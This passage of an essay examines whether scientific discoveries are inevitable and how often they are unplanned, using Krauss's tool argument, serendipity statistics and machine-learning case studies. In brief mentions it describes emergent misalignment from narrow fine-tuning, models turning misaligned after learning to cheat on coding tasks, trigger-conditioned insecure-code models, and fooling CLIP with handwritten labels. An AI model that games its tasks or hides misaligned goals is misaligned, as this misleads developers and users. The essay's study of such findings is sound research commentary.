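which is 88% for 20 groups but only 19% for two. A funder who cut 18 of the 20 groups to avoid duplication would turn a likely discovery into an unlikely one. Going from 20 groups to 40 would raise the chance only from 88% to 99%. Merton wanted to know where that point of diminishing returns lies for different kinds of problem, and he admitted that he had barely formulated the question.

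He also denied that a discovery enters science as soon as somebody makes it, since many go unnoticed until somebody makes them again. For example, according to *The virtue of innovation*, John Burdon Sanderson and Joseph Lister both saw *Penicillium* moulds act against bacteria 58 years before Alexander Fleming did. After Fleming's chance observation, Ernst Chain, Howard Florey and others took more than ten years to develop an effective way of producing penicillin. The observation looks inevitable because at least three people made it, but of these three sightings only Fleming's led to a medicine.

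### The argument from new tools

*Predictable serendipity* (2026), by Alexander Krauss of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, explains how people who use the same kind of tool could come across the same thing without looking for it. An improved microscope revealed cells, a discharge tube revealed X-rays, and a new spectrograph revealed the first known planet outside the solar system. Krauss argues that each discoverer was an early user of a powerful instrument, and that other researchers with the same instrument could have made the same discovery.

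His sample contains all 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in science from 1901 to 2022. He also included discoveries from science textbooks that list the 100 greatest scientists, according to *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), a blog summary of the study. He found that about one in six discoveries had a reported moment of serendipity, and that these typically came soon after a new tool, often from exploratory research with it.

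In a book on the same subject, Krauss puts the average time between a new tool and the discovery it led to at 30 years in the 1800s, 21 in the first half of the twentieth century, 10 in the second half and 6 since then. The careers website AcademicJobs reports, from another of his papers, that 51% of the discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool. Almost half therefore took more than four years, which is a long time in machine learning.

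The same report divides the Nobel discoveries by where the tool came from. In 47% of cases the discoverers adopted somebody else's tool, in 25% they had invented it themselves, and in the remaining 28% the tool was itself the discovery. The inevitability view is strongest for the first group, because other people already had the tool, whereas someone who builds a new one may be the only person able to use it for years.

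### Does the tool explain the timing?

Some discoveries could not have been made before a particular tool existed, just as nobody could have seen cells without a microscope. It is much harder to show that a discovery had to come soon after the tool.

Krauss's sample consists only of successes. It leaves out tools that revealed nothing surprising for decades, and people who had the right tool but missed what it could have revealed. We can therefore say that major discoveries tend to involve new tools, but not how often a new tool quickly leads to one.

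His definition of a new tool is also very broad. In *Discovery tools*, a companion paper on the Nobel discoveries, Krauss (2026) counts a discovery as relying on a new method if the method was recently developed and the researchers were the first to apply it to their problem. The new method can be an extension of an old one, a combination of two, or one borrowed from another field. If he used the same rule for serendipitous discoveries, few of them would probably lack a new tool, because most original experiments do something for the first time.

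A short gap between a tool and a discovery can also arise by chance. Suppose that useful tools reach a field at random, one every two years on average. A discovery whose timing had nothing to do with them would still come an average of two years after the latest tool. The average is two years rather than one because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long interval between tools than in a short one. If tools arrived three times as often, the average gap would shrink to eight months, even though the tools still had no influence on the timing. Krauss's falling averages may partly reflect a faster supply of tools.

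AcademicJobs reports that he used regression and other statistical methods to test whether tools cause discoveries. His best models had an R² of 0.25, meaning they accounted for about a quarter of the variation in what they were meant to predict. Luck, money and people's interests could explain much of the rest.

Pievani has a more basic objection. History happened only once, so nobody can test what would have happened otherwise, and hindsight makes a series of coincidences look inevitable. He is right that nobody can prove a particular discovery was inevitable, but evidence about other people who had the same opportunity can still make that claim more or less likely.

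### Similar discoveries that were not the same

The main objection to counting cases where people independently made the same discovery is that the discoveries often turn out to be different. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus and studying how species are distributed on islands, but they developed the idea differently. Whether they made one discovery or two depends on how detailed the description is.

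In machine learning, too, whether two groups made the same discovery depends on how the discovery is described. In 2013, Biggio's group and Szegedy's team both published the finding that an attacker can fool a nonlinear model by following its gradient, but only Szegedy's team reported that a change too small to see can fool a network trained on photographs.

Outlier features are another case. Earlier reports described unusual dimensions in smaller language models but did not connect them with the failure of 8-bit rounding. Attention sinks and massive activations are related to outlier features but distinct from them, and were identified later.

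One test of whether two findings are the same is whether one could have replaced the other. An engineer who had read only the earlier work on small models would not have known why 8-bit rounding failed at 6.7 billion weights, so that work came close but did not find the same thing. Biggio's attack could have warned people that neural networks were insecure, but it did not lead to the surge in deep learning research that followed Szegedy's paper.

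### How long the tools had been available

The table applies Krauss's test to five findings from machine learning. It gives the newest tool or model each finding needed, when outsiders could first use it, and when the finding became public.

| Finding | Newest thing it needed | Available | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's multimodal neurons | CLIP itself | January 2021 | March 2021 | 2 months |
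| Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o | OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o | August 2024 | February 2025 | 6 months |
| Outlier features that ruin 8-bit rounding | Open language models with about 6 billion weights | June 2021 | August 2022 | 14 months |
| Grokking | The transformer | June 2017 | January 2022 | 4½ years |
| Subliminal learning in digit networks | Distillation | 2015 or earlier | July 2025 | At least 10 years |

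Choosing the "newest thing" takes some judgement, and publication can come long after discovery, as it did with Szegedy. The CLIP team worked at OpenAI, so it did not have to wait for the public release. But these problems are too small to explain a range from two months to ten years.

The gaps were short for findings about new, large models. Once CLIP existed, anyone who could view its neurons was likely to find some that responded to both pictures and words. Outlier features were also hard to miss, because they interfered with rounding to 8 bits, which many people wanted to do. The technique was not new, but it failed badly only in large models that had recently become available. Together with the near misses in smaller models, this makes outlier features the strongest case for inevitability among the five discoveries. Somebody else would probably have explained the failure within a year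 or so.

The two long gaps are much harder to explain by the availability of tools. Any group with a graphics processor could have found grokking in 2018, and for a decade people had been able to train one digit network to imitate another's meaningless outputs. In both cases, people lacked a reason to try. This supports Merton's insistence that attention matters as well as tools, and it suggests that both findings could have taken several more years without the people who published them.

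Emergent misalignment falls between these extremes. OpenAI had let customers fine-tune weaker models since 2021. The team whose coding tasks Betley's group borrowed came close to finding it, having already trained models to write insecure code. That team was studying whether such behaviour survives safety training, and it did not report a general change in the models' character. Its models wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present, which may also have hidden any wider misalignment.

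Betley's survey suggests that few people were looking for the effect, but someone would probably have found it before long. Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can also become misaligned, and companies that train models to write code have good reason to study cheating. Someone at one of these companies might well have noticed the misalignment within a year or two, though companies may not publish faults they find in their own products.

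### What an earlier discovery is worth

In the simplest case, the value of making an inevitable discovery early is

months gained × benefit per month.

In safety, the benefit of an earlier finding is uneven because much of it depends on whether the finding comes before a particular decision. If a company releases a model every four months, a finding made six months sooner will be in time for one or two extra releases, while one made a month sooner has only a one in four chance of being in time for an extra release.

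The value of making a discovery six months earlier also depends on how long there is to prepare. Six months is 5% of the remaining time if dangerous systems are ten years away, and 25% if they are two years away.

An early finding is most useful when people can act on it straight away. A developer who knows about emergent misalignment can test a newly fine-tuned model on the skill it was trained in and also ask it about its goals and everyday problems. These extra questions take little effort and could reveal misalignment before release.

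Early discovery is much less useful for other findings, such as adversarial examples, because nobody has a reliable way to fix the problem they reveal. An early discovery may also have no effect if nobody pays attention to it, as with the sightings of mould before Fleming's. Publication can also help attackers before it helps anyone else. For example, anyone who read about CLIP's multimodal neurons learned that a handwritten label could fool the model.

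### Evidence that would settle a case

The most convincing evidence would be a dated record, such as a training log, message or abandoned draft, showing that somebody else saw the same thing before they could have heard of the discovery. A survey of researchers immediately after a surprising publication could collect such records before people lose them or persuade themselves that they knew all along.

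It would also help to count the people who had the chance and missed it. OpenAI could in principle count the customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow, harmful data between August 2024 and February 2025, though it might not know which of them then asked the model about anything else. If 100 groups did both and none noticed anything strange, each group's chance of noticing was probably below 3%, because at 3% there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them noticed. If only three groups did both, we could infer almost nothing from the fact that none of them noticed.

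A more direct test would be to give the original tools and starting question to AI agents whose training data ended before the finding became public, and see how many made the same discovery. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues did something similar when they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, but a test of serendipity would have to withhold the question that led to the surprise. If many agents found emergent misalignment after being asked only to study self-awareness, that would be strong evidence that people would soon have found it too. If few did, the result would be harder to interpret, since agents often ignore odd results that a curious person would pursue.

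## How often discoveries are unplanned

Nobody knows what share of scientific discoveries are unplanned. Published estimates run from about 6% to 70%, mainly because they count different things.

People argued for decades about how often discoveries are unplanned, with very little data. Bhaven Sampat and Yaqub began one project from the idea that serendipity is "a hypothesis, not a fact". They later worked on the largest study so far, *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024), which compares American biomedical grants with the resulting papers. Other studies are smaller. *Using 'Citation Classics' to study the incidence of serendipity in scientific discovery* (Campanario, 1996) examines what scientists wrote about their own highly cited papers. *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery* (Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson, 2012) counts drugs, and *Predictable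 serendipity* (Krauss) counts major discoveries. The last row of the table is a claim that people often repeat without a source.

| Unit counted | Sample | What counts as unplanned | Result | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical paper, paired with its grant | 1.25 million pairs from 90,962 grants | The paper has at least one topic that the grant lacked | 70%, or 58% with similar topics grouped | A new topic may surprise nobody |
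| Major discovery | More than 750, including all Nobel Prize discoveries in science to 2022 | Somebody reported a moment of serendipity | About 1 in 6 | Only famous successes |
| Highly cited paper | 205 commentaries by authors | The author mentions chance or luck | 8.3% | Authors choose what to tell |
| Drug on the market | 1,437 drugs | At least one of four publications credits a lucky event | 5.8%, or 24.1% with chemical relatives | Drugs missing from those publications count as planned |
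| "Discovery" | None given | None given | Up to 50% | Probably a count of laboratory results |

### A new topic is not a surprise

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, sorts its grants into categories such as "chronic pain", but not the resulting papers. Aslan's team therefore trained a program on the summaries of grants that the NIH had categorised, then used it to categorise the papers. If a diabetes grant led to a paper that also dealt with kidney disease, kidney disease counted as an "unexpected" category for that paper.

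Some categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so the team grouped the categories into 32 clusters. This reduced the share of papers with something new from 70% to 58%. Allowing for the program's errors in assigning categories lowered the two figures to 66% and 55%, respectively.

The program seems to detect changes of topic fairly well. Two experts classified 38 grants and one paper from each by hand, using a different list of diseases. They found a new disease in 18 of the 19 papers where the program had found one, and in 4 of the 19 where it had not. But this check cannot show that anybody was surprised, and Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that an "unexpected" category may not have surprised the investigators. The title of an earlier version of the study, *Cross-category spillovers* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2023), describes the measurement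 better. Huxley's magazine article *THE RANDOM WORLD* treats the changes of topic as surprises, reporting that 58% of the papers contained outcomes "no one had anticipated".

A grant proposal is also an imperfect record of what a scientist wants to find out. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that some researchers may have aimed their applications at a particular disease because funding was available for it. A biologist interested in how cells divide might apply for a cancer grant and then publish a paper on cell division, as intended.

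The 70% figure also depends on a low bar, because a single new category is enough. Suppose that every paper has five categories and that each has a 20% chance of being absent from the grant, independently of the others. The share of papers with at least one new category would be

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67,

although four out of five categories were in the grant. In the real data, an average of 40% of a paper's categories were new, or 33% after grouping. Only 13% of papers had no category in common with their grant (11% after grouping). So it is equally true that 70% of papers strayed from the proposal and that 87% stayed at least partly on target. Aslan and colleagues accept that their results give some support both to Vannevar Bush, who thought science could not be tied to specific goals, and to his opponents.

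The comparison between types of grant is more useful for choosing research. Papers from grants that answered an NIH call for research on a specified problem were about 4 percentage points more likely to have a new category than papers from other grants, after allowing for things like the size of the grant. The difference is small and may not be causal, but if setting a target discouraged unexpected work, as Bush argued, these papers should have been less likely to have one. The result for disease-focused grants fits his argument better, since the share of new categories in their papers was slightly smaller, by about 3 percentage points.

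According to Huxley, Yaqub thinks funders who are open to the unexpected should give larger grants for longer. The data only weakly support making grants larger. An extra million dollars was associated with an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a new category, while each additional year between the start of the grant and the paper was associated with an increase of about 0.9 points.

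Aslan's team also repeated the calculation for the most cited 10%, 5% and 1% of papers, and the results changed by 1.4% at most. If straying from the proposal tended to produce the best work, the most cited papers should have strayed further. This is only weak evidence against the exploration view, because citations and changes of topic are rough measures of value and surprise. It suggests that changing topic is a routine part of research, and that much of it happens in papers that would not count as discoveries.

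### What authors remember

Campanario's study comes closer to what most people mean by a lucky discovery. He analysed 205 commentaries, drawn from the 400 most cited papers, from "Citation Classics", a feature in the periodical Current Contents in which scientists told the story behind a highly cited paper. According to McCay-Peet and Wells (2017), in *Serendipity in the Sciences*, scientists reported in 17 of these commentaries that chance or luck had played a part. Only 1–2% of the commentaries used the word "serendipity", so searching for it would have missed most of the cases.

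With only 17 cases, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%. *Serendipity in Scientific Research* (Ross, Copeland and Firestein, 2024) also overstates the result by describing the 8.3% as scientists who attributed their discovery to serendipity, when they had only mentioned that luck was involved somewhere in the project.

Authors can leave luck out of their papers. In his 1956 paper on floppy-eared rabbits, Thomas wrote only that he had injected the animals with papain "for reasons not relevant to the present discussion", as McCay-Peet and Wells point out. Anyone who classified discoveries by reading the original papers would miss the accident.

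Accounts of a discovery can also add luck that wasn't there. Oskar Minkowski produced diabetes in a dog by removing its pancreas, and according to the popular account, he noticed the sugar in its urine because flies gathered around it. Minkowski denied this. RAPS's *Serendipity and Drug Discoveries* says his denial is unsurprising because scientists dislike admitting to accidents. That is a poor reason to believe the popular account, because if a scientist's denial counts as a sign of embarrassment, no testimony could ever show that a discovery was planned.

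These errors push the count in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The bias probably varies with fame. A Nobel Prize brings lectures, biographies and interviews, which give a lucky moment many chances to be recorded or embellished. Most papers get none of these, so Krauss's figure of one in six may be too high for ordinary research, even if every story behind it is true. Famous discoveries may also have been unplanned more often than ordinary ones, because a result that nobody was looking for may be more likely to open a new field and win a prize.

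Surveys of working scientists aren't limited to famous discoveries, but they still rely on memory. Ross and colleagues, citing Herbert, Plume and colleagues (2022) in *Tales of the Unexpected*, report a 2016 survey of more than 3,000 researchers that put the rate at 17%. This almost exactly matches Krauss's figure, but probably by coincidence, because living researchers and the discoverers of X-rays and cells are such different groups.

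### Lucky drugs and their relatives

Serendipity looks easier to measure in drug discovery, because there is an official list of the drugs that reached the market. Hargrave-Thomas and her colleagues took 1,437 approved drugs and looked for stories about their origins in three books and one article. They counted a discovery as serendipitous only if it involved both a chance event and somebody who understood its importance, which gave them 84 drugs, or 5.8% of the total. The chance event happened in the laboratory for 31 of these drugs and in the clinic for the other 53. For example, dimenhydrinate was an allergy drug until somebody in a clinical trial noticed that it prevented travel sickness.

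The figure that people remember, 24.1%, is larger because the team also counted 263 drugs that were chemical relatives of the serendipitous ones and treated the same condition, which brought the total to 347. Penicillin alone contributed 21 relatives, including ampicillin and amoxicillin. Chemists made many of these relatives by deliberately modifying a drug they knew was useful, so the larger figure measures how many drugs trace back to lucky events, not how often such events occur. Counting relatives also raises the serendipitous share of cancer drugs from 15% (13 of 88) to 35.2%.

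Two of the four publications were about serendipity, and the other two were more general histories. Together they named 84 drugs as serendipitous discoveries, but any drug that none of them discussed was counted as planned. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues therefore think the true share of serendipitous discoveries could be higher. It could also be lower, because their clinical list consists of drugs that turned out to help with a condition other than the one they were developed for. Minoxidil, for example, is on the list because its effect on hair was a surprise, but it had already lowered blood pressure as intended. It would be better to count each use of a drug separately, since one use can be planned and another unplanned.

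Ross and colleagues cite this paper for a rate "as high as 33%". Its own figures are 5.8%, 24.1% and 35.2%.

### Where "up to 50%" comes from

Times Higher Education's *How to enhance your chances of serendipitous research discoveries* gives the highest of the popular figures, reporting that unnamed "some observers" credit serendipity with up to 50% of scientific discoveries. Rachel Herbert, who wrote the article, works for the publisher Elsevier and refers readers to *Tales of the Unexpected*, which she co-wrote.

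Other versions of the claim credit Dunbar and his colleague Jonathan Fugelsang with an estimate that 30–50% of all discoveries are accidental in some sense. The estimate is similar to Dunbar's finding in molecular biology laboratories that about half of the results contradicted a prediction, but that finding is about results rather than discoveries. A Wired article quoted in Foresight Institute's *learning from science* correctly describes the figure as a share of the scientists' data, reporting that more than 50% was unexpected, and more than 75% in some laboratories.

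The word "results" probably became "discoveries" as people repeated the figure. The difference matters because a laboratory could be surprised by half its data and still make all its discoveries as planned. Without another source, the 50% figure is not a sound estimate of how often discoveries are unplanned.

### A count for machine learning

None of these estimates covers machine learning, and according to Huxley's article, nobody has done a study like Aslan's outside biomedicine. Even a small count of unplanned discoveries in machine learning would be useful, and it would not be difficult to do.

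A study of how often discoveries are unplanned should start from a list that somebody else compiled for another purpose. Several machine learning conferences give "test of time" awards to papers that are still influential about ten years after publication. Including every winner from a few conferences over a fixed period would prevent the researchers from picking cases because they make good stories. But such a list would leave out recent work, including grokking and emergent misalignment, and it may contain little about safety.

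Two people should then classify each paper without seeing each other's answers. They need to agree beforehand on how to classify hard cases. Yaqub gives the example of Salvarsan, an early drug that Paul Ehrlich found on his 606th attempt. Some writers have called this serendipity, but it could equally be called persistence. Machine learning has many similar cases, in which a team tries hundreds of variations on a network and one of them works. The two people would also have to record whether each project had a stated goal.

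Evidence of the researchers' original aim should date from before the result, such as grant applications, early drafts, e-mails or experiment logs. If none survives, the discovery should be classified as "unknown". Otherwise, Thomas's rabbits and the OpenAI team's forgotten training run would both be classified as planned.

In an invented example with 30 papers, each classifier marks 6 as unplanned, but they agree on only 4 of these. They also agree that 22 papers were planned, so their answers match for 26 papers out of 30, or 87%. That sounds better than it is, because two people who each marked a random 20% of the papers would agree on 68% of them by chance:

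0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68.

A common measure, Cohen's kappa, shows how far they got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

(0.87 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.58.

With disagreement on this scale, the estimate would be 13% if only papers that both raters marked were counted, and 27% if papers that either rater marked were counted. Broad categories would help raters agree. In Aslan's study, the two experts' agreement was 0.89 (where 1 is perfect) when they sorted papers into broad groups of diseases, but 0.68 when they had to choose the exact disease.

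Now suppose that the two classifiers discuss the disputed papers and settle on 6 unplanned findings out of 30, which is 20%. If the 30 papers were a random sample of influential work, the 95% interval for the true share would be

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is 0.2, n is 30 and z is 1.96. This comes to 0.234 ± 0.139, or about 9.5% to 37%. The count could therefore not distinguish a field where one important finding in ten is unplanned from one where more than a third are. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side would take roughly 250 papers, which is more than a few conferences' awards could supply.

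Missing documents could add more uncertainty than the small sample does. If the classifiers had to mark 10 of the other 24 papers as unknown, the number of unplanned findings could be anywhere from 6 to 16, or 20% to 53%, before allowing for sampling error. The formula also does not correct for the fact that award committees do not choose papers at random.

### Discoveries per unit of effort

Even a perfect count of unplanned findings would not be enough for a funder to choose research, because it would give only their share of all findings and not how much each way of working produces for the effort involved.

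The first step is to separate unplanned findings from undirected research. If 4 of the 6 unplanned findings in the example came from projects with a stated goal, only 2 of the 30 papers, or 7%, are to the credit of exploration. The second step is to find out how much effort exploration took. If exploration takes a share e of all effort and yields a share f of the major findings, its productivity compared with goal-directed work is

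(f / e) / ((1 − f) / (1 − e)).

The table shows what this means for a field with 100 major findings, 30 of which came from exploration. All the numbers are invented.

| Exploration's share of effort | Findings per 1% of effort, exploration | Findings per 1% of effort, goal-directed work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.78 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.88 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

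The same 30 findings make exploration look almost four times as productive as goal-directed work, equally productive or less than half as productive. Which of these is right depends entirely on the first column, and none of the studies above measured it. (The ratio also treats all major findings as equally valuable, which they are not.)

The first column is hard to fill in because failed exploration leaves so few records. Copeland notes that people seldom publish accounts of discoveries that were never made. Ross and colleagues call the result a "publication bias" in stories of serendipity, since people tell them only when they end well.

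Suppose records show that 100 months of exploration produced 30 findings and 900 months of goal-directed work produced 70. Exploration then yields 0.30 findings a month and goal-directed work yields 0.078, a ratio of 3.9 (the first row of the table). If researchers also spent 200 unrecorded months on exploration that produced nothing, the true rate for exploration is 0.10 and the ratio falls to 1.3. With more than about 286 unrecorded months, exploration would be less productive than goal-directed work. Some failed goal-directed work also goes unrecorded, which would raise the ratio, but probably less of it does, because a funded project leaves a proposal and a budget.

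Large studies can also leave out failures. Aslan's team dropped grants that had produced no papers, or none that the program could classify, which cut their sample by about 15%, from 157,871 projects to 134,964. This was reasonable for a study of what papers are about, but the data cannot show whether some kinds of grant fail more often. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, by Li, Azoulay and Sampat, used a better design for that purpose. It linked 27 years of NIH grants to patents and reported the results as a share of all grants, including grants that led to nothing. About 10% of all grants generated a patent.

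An experiment would be better still. Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* proposes comparing conventionally funded projects with projects whose researchers are free to follow the work wherever it leads. If funders assigned researchers to the two groups at random and tracked them all, the results would include failed exploration. They would need to compare the value of each group's findings rather than the number of surprises. According to Huxley, Copeland doubts that freedom makes accidents more frequent and thinks it mainly helps scientists use their opportunities better.

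Machine learning laboratories could collect some of the missing data without an experiment. Their computing clusters can log every training run, including those that researchers never report. If researchers labeled each run as exploratory or goal-directed when they started it, so that hindsight couldn't affect the label, a laboratory could later calculate how much computing time each kind of work had used.
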